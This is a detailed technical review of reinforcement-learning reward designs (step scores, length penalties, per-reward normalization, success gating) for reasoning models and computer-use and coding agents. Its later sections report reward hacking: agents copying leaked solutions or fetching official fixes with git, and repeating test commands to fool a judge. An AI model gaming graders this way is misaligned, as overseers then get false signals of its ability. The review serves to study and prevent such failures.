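A language model can easily split a mathematical step into several because the steps are only text, but a computer-use agent has to act, so adding steps is harder. Wan and colleagues trained computer-use agents with a reward equal to a graded trajectory score plus twice the mean step score. They tested the step term separately in one setting, with the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B working in the presentation program Impress.

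| Reward | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|
| Rule-based check | 30.43% |
| Judge's verdict, yes or no | 35.94% |
| Judge's graded score | 33.62% |
| Judge's graded score + 2 × mean step score | 38.84% |

The step term added 5.2 points to the graded score. Both with and without the term, the agent attempted each of 23 test tasks three times at each of five checkpoints during training. It succeeded in 134 of 345 attempts with the step term and 116 of 345 without it.

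Wan and colleagues repeated three of their runs and estimated a standard deviation of about 2.0 points between runs. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of about 2.8 points. If that estimate holds for this setting, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 5.2 points, in either direction, about one time in six, allowing for how little data the estimate is based on. The gain over the plain yes-or-no verdict is only 2.9 points, about one standard error.

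The result is more credible because nobody tuned the weight of 2 to get the best score. Without that tuning, though, the experiment can't show how much the result depends on the weight.

Across six combinations of agent and application, the full reward beat the rule-based check by 3.3 points on average, with a standard error of 1.15. This is stronger evidence for the judge as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the step term.

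Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding each step with the trajectory reward plus twice that step's score. Compared with the default, test success changed as follows.

| Agent | Chrome | Impress | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | −1.7 | +1.5 | −10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −4.9 | −4.6 | +10.3 |

The average change is −1.6 points, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Both large changes are in the operating-system tasks. The test set has only 12 of these, so one task going from always failing to always succeeding moves the result by 8.3 points.

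Inaccurate step labels may explain why giving each step its own reward didn't help. On a benchmark of deliberately hard cases, only 44.5% of the steps the judge flagged as wrong were actually wrong, and it found only a third of the wrong steps. Averaging step scores over a trajectory smooths out some of these mistakes, whereas a reward for each step applies every mistake to a particular action.

### Does averaging prevent longer attempts?

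Wan and colleagues say that averaging the step scores means a longer attempt "earns no extra reward for taking more steps". *rePIRL* (2026), which trains a process reward model for mathematical reasoning, also uses an average instead of a sum to limit reward hacking. But Rahman and colleagues also used an average in their mixed reward, and their model doubled the length of a solution.

The computer-use agents had less opportunity to do the same. An ordinary step scored 0 instead of 1, the step term had a narrow range, and each training attempt was limited to 15 actions. They also trained for only 75 iterations, while the 39-step solution comes from iteration 270.

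These differences make step inflation less likely, but Wan and colleagues don't report how many steps their agents took during training, so their claim about averaging is untested. A plot of the average number of actions per attempt over training, with and without the step term, would show whether the claim holds for their agents.

### Step rewards learned from successes and failures

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces iStar, a method that scores steps without a rubric or human labels. iStar trains a second model on pairs of attempts at the same task, one better than the other, so that it assigns a higher probability to actions typical of the better attempts. To score a step, iStar divides the probability the second model gives the action by the probability the agent's previous policy gave it, takes the logarithm, and multiplies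 by a constant. The second model keeps learning from the agent's latest attempts.

iStar also keeps the two signals apart. It normalizes the outcome rewards over attempts and the step rewards over all steps in the group, and only then adds the two advantages. The experiments include a version that merges the learned step rewards into the outcome reward first, as a composite reward does.

One test environment is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. The game has its own step rewards: +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and −0.1 for every step. WebShop, a simulated online shop, has no step rewards. All runs in this comparison used the training algorithm RLOO, which is similar to GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

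| Reward signal | WebShop success | Sokoban success |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Outcome + the game's own step rewards | – | 87.5% |
| Learned step rewards merged into the outcome reward | 81.3% | 88.3% |
| Learned rewards for each token | 82.0% | 89.1% |
| Learned step rewards as a separate advantage (iStar) | 89.1% | 93.0% |

The game's own rewards barely helped, perhaps because they include no extra penalty for the mistakes that matter most. Pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, but the penalty is 0.1, the same as for any harmless move. A model that compares solved and unsolved puzzles can learn to give that push a much lower score.

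Each figure in the table comes from one run, so the smaller differences may be noise. Liu and colleagues repeated the main comparison with three random seeds. On WebShop, iStar averaged 86.5%, compared with 77.4% with the outcome reward alone. On Sokoban, it averaged 91.7%, compared with 86.3%. They did not repeat the merged version, which is the closest to the composite reward.

Liu and colleagues conclude that credit for a step should depend on whether the whole attempt succeeded. Adding the step's advantage to the attempt's advantage doesn't guarantee this, since the sum can still be positive in a failed attempt if the step's advantage is large enough. They also found that the agents' attempts became shorter as success rose, so step inflation can't explain the gains.

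The paper's introduction overstates a third result, on simulated social conversations. According to the introduction, goal achievement improved by up to 14% and 48%, but the scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16 on a ten-point scale, or by about 2% and 7%.

### When step scores helped

The most successful runs kept an outcome check in the reward. *PAPO* (2026) tested a reward without one, made only of rubric scores for reasoning quality. Accuracy first rose to 44.0%. After iteration 300, responses grew much longer because wordy answers scored better. After iteration 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 iterations while the reward reached its maximum.

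Multiplying the rubric score by 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one prevented this collapse, but the results were close to those from training on correctness alone. *PAPO* attributes the similarity to groups in which every answer is correct and the rubric scores are similar, which leaves almost no advantage. This explanation is probably incomplete, because group normalization magnifies even slight differences between the scores.

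An outcome check was not enough to prevent gaming when the agent could raise the step term by changing the number of steps. Training on summed scores collapsed even with verified answers, and the mixed reward led to inflation even though the verdict had more than half the weight. The runs where step scores seemed to help all limited this opportunity. PURE used the minimum step score, the computer-use agents were capped at 15 actions, and iStar's scorer kept learning which actions led to success.

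Scorers that stay fixed during training are easier to exploit. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports clear signs of reward hacking with a scorer trained on 10,000 attempts. Training several scorers on different parts of the data didn't solve the problem, because all their ratings of the agent rose together.

Success gating is the strictest way to tie step scores to the outcome, but it removes the signal early in training, when every attempt still fails. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes web agents that earned step rewards by repeatedly filling in form fields without ever submitting the form. Its compromise is to reward progress that a program can verify from the state of the page and to gate only the extra terms, such as efficiency.

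The experiments provide little evidence about that early stage, although it is the main reason for adding step scores. Before reinforcement learning, the mathematics models already solved at least a third of their test problems, and the agents in the iStar experiments completed 14% to 22% of their tasks. None of the four main experiments gives separate results for tasks where every attempt failed at first, so they can't show whether step scores help an agent succeed for the first time.

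## Experiments that penalize length

The experiments on step scores mostly left out the length penalty. Other teams have tested length penalties directly, usually on language models that write out long reasoning before answering a mathematics problem. These teams count tokens instead of steps and want to make the model cheaper to run without losing accuracy. This section gives training length in updates, one for each round of attempts.

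### Five runs on one small model

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, with 11 different rewards. They trained with each reward for 1,200 updates and kept everything else the same, including the roughly 15,000 training problems and the group size of 16. Before training, the model solved 88.8% of MATH-500 and used 5,553 tokens per answer.

Five of the runs tested the effect of also adding a length term to the reward for wrong answers. In all five, a correct answer earned 1 plus a brevity bonus of 0.3 × (1 − ℓ/L), where ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens and L is the limit of 8,192. A weight β set the size of the separate length term for wrong answers. Two runs had β = 0 and differed only in their random seed. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and average tokens per answer.

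| β | Update 400 | Update 600 | Update 800 | Update 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 88.6% / 4,678 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 84.4% / 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 87.8% / 2,778 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 67.8% / 970 | 59.6% / 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 65.8% / 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 62.8% / 832 | 61.8% / 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8% / 3,874 | 87.6% / 2,912 | 82.8% / 1,812 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

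Four of the five runs collapsed late in training, losing 23 to 29 points of accuracy. At update 400, their answers were already 30% to 50% shorter and accuracy was still within two points of where it started, so a team that stopped there would have reported a success.

The surviving run also lost more accuracy on two other tests than on MATH-500. On OlympiadBench, a harder test, its accuracy fell from 55.3% to 33.2%, close to the 30.1% to 32.5% of three runs that the paper counts as collapsed. On AIME 2025, its correct answers fell from nine to three out of 30. A model trained on correctness alone kept its accuracy on all four tests and still shortened its MATH-500 answers by 26%, so some of the shortening doesn't require a length penalty.

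### Are wrong answers to blame?

Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to the length term on wrong answers, and propose two ways it could happen. In a group with both right and wrong answers, each extra token slightly lowers a wrong answer's advantage, and this pressure adds up over hundreds of updates. In a group with only wrong answers, group normalization turns differences in length into a full-strength signal. Lee and colleagues claim a divergence here, but the effect is the amplification described earlier. The model then reasons less, gets more answers wrong, and comes under more pressure to be short.

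This argument holds only if the reward falls as a wrong answer gets longer. In the paper's printed formula, the reward for a wrong answer is −β(1 − ℓ/L), which rises with length. With β = 0.10, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets −0.088 and one of 7,000 tokens gets −0.015. The appendix that lists each reward has the same sign. If the formula is right, three of the collapsed runs penalized longer wrong answers less, and the proposed mechanism can't explain their collapse.

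The timing of the collapse fits the printed formula better than the explanation. The paper marks the collapse as starting at update 600 with β = 0.01, at 800 with β = 0.05 and at 1,000 with β = 0.10. Up to update 600, answers were also longer with a larger β. This pattern would be expected if β lengthened answers and so delayed a collapse that had some other cause. It could also be chance, since the two runs with β = 0 differed by 1,900 tokens at update 400, while the other three spanned only about 1,000.

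Two published methods in the same comparison raise the same doubt. As the paper prints them, ReCut scores a wrong answer as −1 divided by the answer's length, which again penalizes short wrong answers most, and GRPO-LEAD gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length. Both collapsed, ReCut to 65.6% and GRPO-LEAD to 55.8%. Of the collapsed rewards whose formulas are printed, only one clearly penalizes long wrong answers. It subtracts 0.3 × ℓ/L from every answer, and that run ended at 68.0% with 561 tokens.

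The paper reports that all eight runs with a continuous length term on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the six runs without it. The eight must include GRPO-LEAD, which has no such term. The five runs in the table are a cleaner but small test. If β had no effect and only one of the five runs did not collapse, there would still be a 40% chance that it was one of the two runs with β = 0.

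All of the rewards that led to collapse were higher for shorter correct answers, and the second run with β = 0 shows that this can be enough to cause collapse. When the model solves a problem 99% of the time, all 16 answers in a group are correct 85% of the time. The rewards in such a group differ only because of length, and the size of the bonus cancels out. Many updates on easy problems therefore teach only brevity, and this habit may spread to problems that need more reasoning, which would explain the collapse. Penalizing long wrong answers may well make this worse, but these runs don't establish it.

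### A bonus that adjusts itself

Lee and colleagues also propose a fix, ACOER, which gives the brevity bonus only to correct answers and adjusts it during training. It compares each answer's length with 85% of the recent average for correct answers, or with 512 tokens if that is higher. The bonus's weight starts at 0.02, grows by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and shrinks by 5% when accuracy has dropped by two points or more over the last 100 updates. If accuracy never dropped, the weight would reach its maximum of 0.5 after 163 increases.

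After 1,200 updates, the model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 using 2,134 tokens, a 62% cut. Its accuracy on OlympiadBench did not change, but on the hardest fifth of the MATH-500 difficulty scale, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

This result is much better than any in the table, but it comes from one run, and a fixed bonus also survived in one run out of two. The printed formula takes the logarithm of a negative number for any correct answer more than 2% longer than the recent average, so the code must limit the bonus in some way the paper doesn't describe.

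Lowering the length penalty's weight when accuracy falls makes sense, given how late the damage appeared in the other runs. But in a group where every answer is correct, the weight cancels out, so lowering it from 0.5 to 0.02 barely changes the pressure to be brief.

### Correct answers that training discourages

Gating a penalty on success protects long failures but not long successes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, illustrate this with six answers to one problem. Three are correct, with 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens. A success-gated penalty lowers their rewards from 1 to 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20, and the wrong answers stay at 0. The group average is now 0.255, which puts the longest correct answer below average. Its advantage drops from 1 to −0.17, and training makes it less likely. (The two figures use different formulas for the standard deviation. With the first formula throughout,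 the drop is from 1 to −0.18.)

The penalty in this example is unusually strong. It subtracts α times a number between 0 and 1 that rises with length, and the rewards above use α = 1. Li and colleagues' experiments used this penalty with α no higher than 0.4. At α = 0.2, the 4,000-token answer would keep an advantage of +0.86, and its advantage becomes negative only when α is above about 0.9.

On easier problems, a much smaller length penalty can give a correct answer a negative advantage. If wrong answers get 0 and a share q of the group is correct, this happens whenever the answer's reward is below q times the average reward of the correct answers. When half the group is correct, the reward has to be less than half that average, but when 90% is correct, it only has to be more than 10% below it.

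A negative advantage for a long correct answer can be acceptable on an easy problem, where it mostly shifts probability to shorter correct answers. It does harm when the length was needed or when the penalty ranks a success below failures, as in another of the paper's examples. There, the reward from a method called ShorterBetter gives a correct answer of 6,400 tokens an advantage of −2.53, while two short wrong answers get −0.35 and −0.28.

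DRPO compares correct answers only with each other. Each gets a positive weight that shrinks exponentially with length, and the weights average 1. With a limit of 8,000 tokens and the paper's strongest setting, the three correct answers in the first example would get weights of 1.85, 0.99 and 0.15. Training still reinforces the longest one, but only weakly, and discourages wrong answers regardless of length.

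On four mathematics tests, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DRPO averaged 71.4% accuracy with 1,502 tokens. The same method without the length term used 3,053 tokens and was 2.6% more accurate in relative terms. The success-gated penalty from the example, trained with RLOO, reached 69.2% with 2,649 tokens, and two other length-penalized methods did worse. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the repair, because DRPO also replaces GRPO's training objective with one from an earlier method, DisCO.

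### Multiplying by length, or cutting answers off

Li and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor that falls as the answer gets longer. They compared this method with the same success-gated penalty and with plain cut-offs, which give no reward to answers that are too long. All runs lasted 800 updates.

| Training | AIME 2024 score | Tokens | MATH-500 score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a length term | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
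| Cut-off at 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Cut-off at 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Success-gated penalty, weight 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Success-gated penalty, weight 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| Reward multiplied by a length factor | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

The cut-offs lowered scores on the hard test. The gated penalty lowered them on the easy one, as expected from the arithmetic, because easy problems produce so many groups in which every answer is correct. A weight of just 0.01 lowered the MATH-500 score by 11 points.

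The multiplied reward did best on both tests, but probably not because of the multiplication. When the task reward is 0 or 1, multiplying it by a length factor leaves failures at 0 and lowers successes according to length, so it is also a success-gated penalty. It also favours shorter answers at full strength when every answer in a group is correct. The two methods differ in the shape of the penalty and in how their designers set its strength, and the table can't show which difference mattered.

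Li and colleagues also tried an ungated reward from the model Kimi k1.5. This reward penalizes the longer wrong answers in a group but gives the shorter ones no bonus. Training collapsed, and they did not report the scores. This is stronger evidence against penalizing long failures than the β runs are, because here the sign of the penalty is clear.

Plain cut-offs look much better in *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025). The NVIDIA team gave no reward to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. They argued that earlier attempts had failed because of the training algorithm, and made three changes to it. They divided advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's. They raised the upper clipping limit, which had been blocking updates to about 1% of tokens, many of them words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" that start a new line of reasoning. They also replaced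 every group whose answers all got the same reward.

With DeepSeek-R1-7B, average length over five tests fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and accuracy rose slightly on all five, including from 55.4% to 55.6% on AIME 2024. With a 1.5-billion-parameter version, length fell from 10,499 tokens to 2,466, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 29.8% to 34.4%. The team then tried three more elaborate penalties with the same algorithm. None gave both shorter answers and higher accuracy than the cut-off, and each produced a different balance between the two.

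The first change alone raised the AIME 2024 score by about three points at equal length. The third, the replacement step, mattered because nearly half the problems early in training had 16 answers that all earned zero, and later almost 40% had 16 that all earned one. Without this step, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens although the limit was 4,000. Replacing these groups probably helped by filling each batch with problems whose answers earned different rewards. Liu and colleagues think instead that the easy problems made the model too brief, but under a cut-off, an all-correct group has no differences in reward, so every advantage in it is zero.

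The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. *DLER* mainly compares its models with the same models before training, while the table above includes a model trained without a length limit. A model trained with a cut-off can improve on its starting point and still miss much of the gain on hard problems that it would have made without the cut-off.

### Normalizing each reward separately

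The same NVIDIA team later tested GDPO, the method described earlier that normalizes each reward separately. Its best-replicated result comes from tool calling, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues report that average accuracy rose from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8% with GDPO, and correct formatting rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation never learned the format, scoring 0% on it.

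They also trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics, giving one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. In a second version, only correct answers could earn the length point.

| Length point | Normalization | AIME 2024 accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Any answer | Together | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Any answer | Separate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
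| Correct answers only | Together | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Correct answers only | Separate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Separate normalization raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points and reduced the number of overlong answers in both versions. Liu and colleagues credit the larger number of distinct advantage values it produces. A simpler explanation is that it gives more weight to whatever is rare. If one answer in 16 is correct and half are short enough, with no link between the two, joint normalization raises the advantage by 1.8 for being correct and by the same amount for being short. Separate normalization raises it by 4.1 for being correct and 2.0 for being short, which favours the occasional success on a hard problem. Late in training, when overlong answers are rare, it penalizes them heavily instead.

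Changing the weights had much less effect. When Liu and colleagues awarded the length point whether or not the answer was correct, lowering its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong AIME answers. The share rose clearly only at 0.25. When they awarded the point only for correct answers, each reduction in weight led to more long answers, as a designer would expect.

Verma (2026) reports the opposite experience with separate normalization in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about Verma's own training runs on one or a few GPUs. The agent was a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Its five-part reward combined overlap with the correct answer, use of the retrieved text, and penalties for tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. Verma also calls the method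 GDPO but explains that it is not NVIDIA's GDPO, although both normalize each part of the reward within the group before combining them.

The runs of the four failed variants are too incomplete to support Verma's conclusion that the approach doesn't suit this kind of task. The first has no recorded score, the second crashed or became unstable, the third ran out of memory around update 213, and the fourth had learned nothing by about update 250. They also used different sets of reward parts, so they aren't repeats of one experiment. The score of the baseline they failed to beat is also uncertain, because two evaluations with 500 questions per dataset gave 30.8% and 23.1%.

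Verma's more convincing explanation is that the correctness signal was diluted. If one attempt in 16 contains a malformed call, separate normalization gives that attempt −3.9 on this part of the reward before weighting, however small the designer meant the penalty to be. NVIDIA's tests combined two or three rewards that all mattered to the user, but when a reward includes several minor penalties, this amplification can outweigh the main goal. Verma also argues that the five parts are correlated, so normalizing them separately makes their signals cancel. However, positively correlated rewards would reinforce each other, and a real conflict between accuracy and search costs would exist under joint normalization too.

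### Success gating in practice

Results from both sources support gating. In the NVIDIA runs, giving the length point only for correct answers raised AIME accuracy by 3.1 points under joint normalization and by 4.6 under separate normalization, but also led to more long answers. The version with gating and separate normalization was the only one to finish above the starting accuracy. *DLER*'s cut-off is also a gated reward, because it rewards only answers that are both correct and short enough. Training with it brought the same starting model to 55.6% on the same test.

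Verma turned to gating after a plain weighted sum of the reward's five parts failed. At update 500, the search agent answered 26.8% of held-out questions correctly. By update 1,000, its accuracy had fallen to 19.9%, although the training reward had risen to about 0.50. The run collapsed at update 1,302. Verma suspected that the length limit was too short and doubled it, but training collapsed again at update 1,416.

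The new reward multiplied the four secondary parts by a gate, F1 × σ(F1), where F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer and σ is the logistic function. The gate equals 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Its smoothness is useful because partly correct answers get partial credit for good behaviour. Verma recommends a smooth gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO never differentiates the reward.

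In a later run without the gate, the agent got worse but did not collapse. That run also used a technique that keeps the policy from becoming too predictable. So the gate probably improved the agent, and the original collapse had more than one cause.

### A length bias in GRPO itself

GRPO can favour some lengths over others even when the reward doesn't depend on length. In its standard form, the algorithm averages the update over each answer's tokens. Two wrong answers with an advantage of −0.58 therefore get the same total push, but the push on each token is 0.00058 if the answer has 1,000 tokens and 0.00015 if it has 4,000. Training discourages the tokens of the long wrong answer only a quarter as strongly. Among correct answers, the short ones get the stronger push per token, so training favours them.

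The usual alternative is to add up the terms for all tokens in the batch and divide the sum by the number of tokens. Every token then counts equally, so a longer answer has more influence overall.

The GRPO objective, as printed in *DRPO*, *GDPO* and *DLER*, already averages within each answer. This causes the length bias, because each token in a long answer receives a smaller share of the penalty. Verma wrongly blames the bias on the second method and recommends averaging within each answer first. Verma did see a more stable reward after making that switch on a coding agent, but added new reward terms in the same run.

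The choice complicates comparisons between length penalties, because this bias may offset a penalty and make it look weak, or add to its effect on correct answers and make it look strong. It also makes training on correctness alone an imperfect control, since the bias affects response length in that run too.

### A coding agent with a gated penalty

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, used a length penalty on an agent that acts. FrogNano is a 4-billion-parameter model from Microsoft Research that fixes problems in software repositories. It trained in five rounds of 200 updates, each with about 300 new tasks. Its reasoning grew longer from round to round, which made training slower, so the team added a penalty in the third round. An attempt that passes the tests with n tokens earns

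R = 1 if n ≤ N, and R = 1 − α ln(n/N) if n > N

where N is a free allowance and α sets the strength. Failed attempts earn 0. The count includes everything the model writes, from reasoning to tool calls, but leaves out what the tools return.

Because the penalty is logarithmic, each doubling of length beyond N lowers the reward by the same 0.69α, so a very long success loses far less than it would under a linear penalty. With α = 0.2, a success would score below a failure only if it were more than about 148 times the allowance. However, a correct solution that hits a limit on time, turns or tokens gets a flat 0.5, so at the same α, a finished solution more than about 12 times the allowance would get less than a correct one that hit a limit.

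Before applying the length penalty, the training code also discards any group whose attempts all got the same task reward. This means no update is based on length alone, even when every attempt in a group succeeds, a case that gating by itself doesn't cover.

Kim and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty. They report that it limited the growth in tokens "without noticeably degrading performance", but they plot the effect without giving numbers. The agent kept improving, solving 53.1% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair, after the second round and 61.5% after the fifth. The tasks also changed each round, so these scores don't isolate the penalty's effect on performance.

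### From tokens to actions

The results about normalization hold for steps as well as tokens, because they depend only on the rewards in a group. A penalty on steps can therefore also give a long but successful run a negative advantage.

However, step counts are coarser than token counts. Two answers almost never have the same number of tokens, but eight successful attempts at a short task may easily all take ten steps, and then the penalty has no effect. If one of them takes 11 instead, its advantage is −2.65. A penalty on steps therefore produces fewer updates based on length alone, but those updates can be just as strong.

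The collapse may look different in an agent. In the runs by Lee and colleagues, the model could halve its reasoning and lose only about a point of accuracy, so training went a long way in the wrong direction before accuracy fell noticeably. An agent that skips a necessary action, such as saving the file, fails and loses the success bonus at once, so training discourages the change immediately. Optional actions are more like reasoning. An agent can stop re-reading files or running tests and still succeed most of the time, so a penalty could eliminate these habits before the success rate drops noticeably.

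Token use and step count can also change independently. FrogNano seldom made several tool calls in one step and took an average of 53.5 steps per task. When Kim and colleagues trained it further on attempts that did combine calls, the average fell to 36.6 steps, and its score was 59.6% instead of 61.5%. Combining calls reduces steps but not necessarily work, so a penalty on steps would have encouraged it, while the penalty on tokens did little to encourage it.

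Choosing the shortest of several FrogNano attempts was not consistently better than choosing one at random. The shortest attempts solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 61.5% for the random choice, and scored 0.4 points higher than the random choice on a second benchmark.

Only Verma's reward, among those in these studies, penalizes the number of tool calls. Verma started a run without that penalty but paused the run at about update 250, too early for a result. The direct evidence on length penalties is therefore about tokens, and most of it comes from math problems that the model could often solve before training.

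## What teams have observed while training agents

Teams that train agents for software and office work sometimes publish what went wrong. Their tasks are longer than most of those in the controlled experiments, and one company trained directly on its users' reactions. Most of these incidents came from errors in the reward's inputs, such as a false verdict or an omitted failure, rather than from how the reward weighted its components.

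### When the judge's pass rate outruns the rule's

Wan and colleagues judged every training attempt twice, once by the reward the agent was learning from and once by the benchmark's own rule. The first section gave their result for CUAJudge, and they tracked three other rewards the same way. The table shows averages over three groups of tasks for the agent Qwen3-VL-8B. The last column gives the agent's success on separate test tasks, again judged by the benchmark's rule.

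| Reward used in training | Rise in its own pass rate | Rise in the rule's pass rate | Own rate minus rule's, start to end | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | +16.0 | +16.0 | 0 to 0 | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | +13.7 | +9.5 | +8.2 to +12.4 | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | +30.1 | +5.1 | −7.4 to +17.7 | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | +7.9 | +5.0 | −16.9 to −13.9 | 25.6% |

CUAJudge's pass rate rose 25 points more than the rule's, and the agent trained on it did worst on the test tasks. The pass rate of SeekJudge, the team's own judge, rose 4.2 points more than the rule's, and that of OS-Themis rose 2.9 points more. But OS-Themis accepted far fewer attempts than the rule throughout, and its agent learned little. A small difference can therefore mean that a judge is hard to fool or only that it seldom accepts anything.

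The excess is an imperfect measure of hacking because the rule is sometimes wrong. In the blind human check described in the first section, a rule was wrong on 48 of about a thousand attempts (about 5%). But a constant error rate would not affect the rises in the table. The rule's wrong rejections would explain all 25 points only if they grew from about 5% of attempts to about 30% during training.

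Rules did worse on another benchmark, AgentRewardBench, where they accepted only 55.9% of the attempts that people counted as successful. If the rule accepted the same share of successes during training, and no failures, the 9.5-point rise under SeekJudge would correspond to a real rise of 17 points. That is more than SeekJudge measured, so the rule's missed successes could explain the whole excess. The 5.1-point rise under CUAJudge would correspond to about 9 points, leaving 21 unexplained. Hacking is the more likely explanation for most of CUAJudge's excess, but the evidence for it under SeekJudge is weak. A blind check of late attempts from the CUAJudge run would provide more direct evidence than either calculation.

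The comparison also favours SeekJudge because Wan and colleagues had fitted the regression model that produces its trajectory score to the rule's verdicts on about a thousand attempts by the untrained agents. The other two judges had no such tuning.

A separate test suggests that a judge like CUAJudge is more likely to accept an attempt when it is shown more screenshots. Wan and colleagues always showed the judge the decisive screenshot, then added more and more screenshots from the same attempt. The share of accepted attempts that had really succeeded fell from 56% to 45%, while the judge missed slightly fewer real successes. An agent could therefore earn the success bonus more often by padding its attempts with extra steps, even if the step scores don't reward padding.

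### Solutions left in the environment

Sometimes the grade is correct for the final files, but the agent produced them by copying. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models with 27 billion parameters on several kinds of task at once. In one task set, CodeWorld, the agent must add a feature to a software project from a written specification. The reward is 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise.

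The agent copied finished versions of the code that were still on the machine, in build folders, package archives and caches. In one early run, it used leaked code in 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts and in 42.84% of those that earned a reward. On a SWE-bench repair task, a model ran `git show` to fetch the official fix from the project's history.

The two percentages imply that at most about 19% of the attempts without leaked code succeeded. This limit assumes that every attempt that used leaked code earned a reward, in which case 28.8% of all attempts earned one. If some of the copying failed, the success rate without leaked code was lower.

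Copying the solution spreads fastest on hard tasks. Zhang and colleagues compare each attempt with the average of the other seven in its group. If one attempt copies the solution and seven honest ones fail, the copy gets an advantage of +1 and each honest attempt gets −0.14. This was probably common, because 83% of the usable CodeWorld tasks had no successes in eight attempts during an initial screening.

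Adding the composite reward's length penalty would have made this worse. Copying a finished file usually takes fewer steps than writing one, so it would have earned more than solving the task. Zhang and colleagues removed the leaked copies and the revealing project history, and protected the test files from changes. They do not report how often the agent found other leaks afterwards.

### Errors that cost nothing

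The same team had a different problem with Claw-Anything, a set of office tasks involving email, calendars and documents, where a language model did part of the grading. At training step 93, one attempt earned the full reward of 1.0 although the software had rejected 90 malformed tool calls over 144 turns. Two training steps later, every Claw-Anything attempt contained rejected calls, 94.3% of all turns were affected, and the reward collapsed.

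The grader barely penalized malformed calls, so training did little to remove them. Training also reinforced any errors that successful attempts happened to contain, because every part of a successful attempt gets the same advantage. The malformed calls aren't reward hacking in the usual sense, because they don't help the agent.

The repair took three tries, each starting from an earlier saved version of the model:

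- Zhang and colleagues restarted from step 70 and deducted 0.1 for each malformed call, with a minimum reward of zero. Performance declined again at step 146.
- They restarted from step 130, halved the token budget and cut the limit on turns from 150 to 50. The next collapse came at step 187.
- They restarted from step 170 and ended an attempt with zero reward at its first malformed call. Training then stayed stable until at least step 270.

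The deduction may not have been enough because the reward cannot fall below zero. An attempt with 10 malformed calls and one with 90 both score zero, so once such errors are common, the penalty no longer favours the cleaner attempt. Ending the attempt at the first error avoids this, as long as some attempts in the group contain no errors.

The last version ran for 100 training steps without a collapse, while the earlier two had lasted 76 and 57. This is some evidence that the repair worked, but each version kept the earlier safeguards, so the improvement can't be attributed to the last change alone. Lenient grading also may not have been the only cause of the collapses. In a later experiment, the team trained on one kind of task at a time instead of mixing all four in each update, and the reward on the office tasks fell to zero by step 25. Tool calls were failing again, even though the rules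 for that stage already penalized a malformed call and ended the attempt.

### Ritual repetition

Step scores can encourage useless actions that a judge mistakes for progress. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) reward an agent for each completed stage of its plan as well as for the outcome. A stage may require the agent to try repeatedly to fix a bug and test the result. A language model checks some of these requirements, and an agent can mislead it by running the same test command several times without fixing anything.

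To stop this, Wang and colleagues added six checks that ordinary code can carry out. They flag:

- the third consecutive run of the same command
- commands that do nothing, such as a pause
- shell commands that only print fixed text
- scripts that only print fixed text
- a turn before the last one that contains no action
- running a command again within a stage when nothing has changed in between

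These checks can reduce the reward for a flagged step but add nothing for a clean one. The agent therefore can't gain reward from them by adding harmless steps, as it can when such steps raise its average step score.

The outcome is worth +1 or −1. In a successful attempt, the verdict on a stage adds or subtracts 0.5 for each step in it. In a failed attempt, it adds or subtracts 0.2. A flag then lowers the step's reward to −1, unless it is already lower. The effect depends heavily on the outcome:

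| Outcome of the attempt | Verdict on the stage | Clean step | Flagged step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Completed | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Success | Not completed | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Failure | Completed | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Failure | Not completed | −1.2 | −1.2 |

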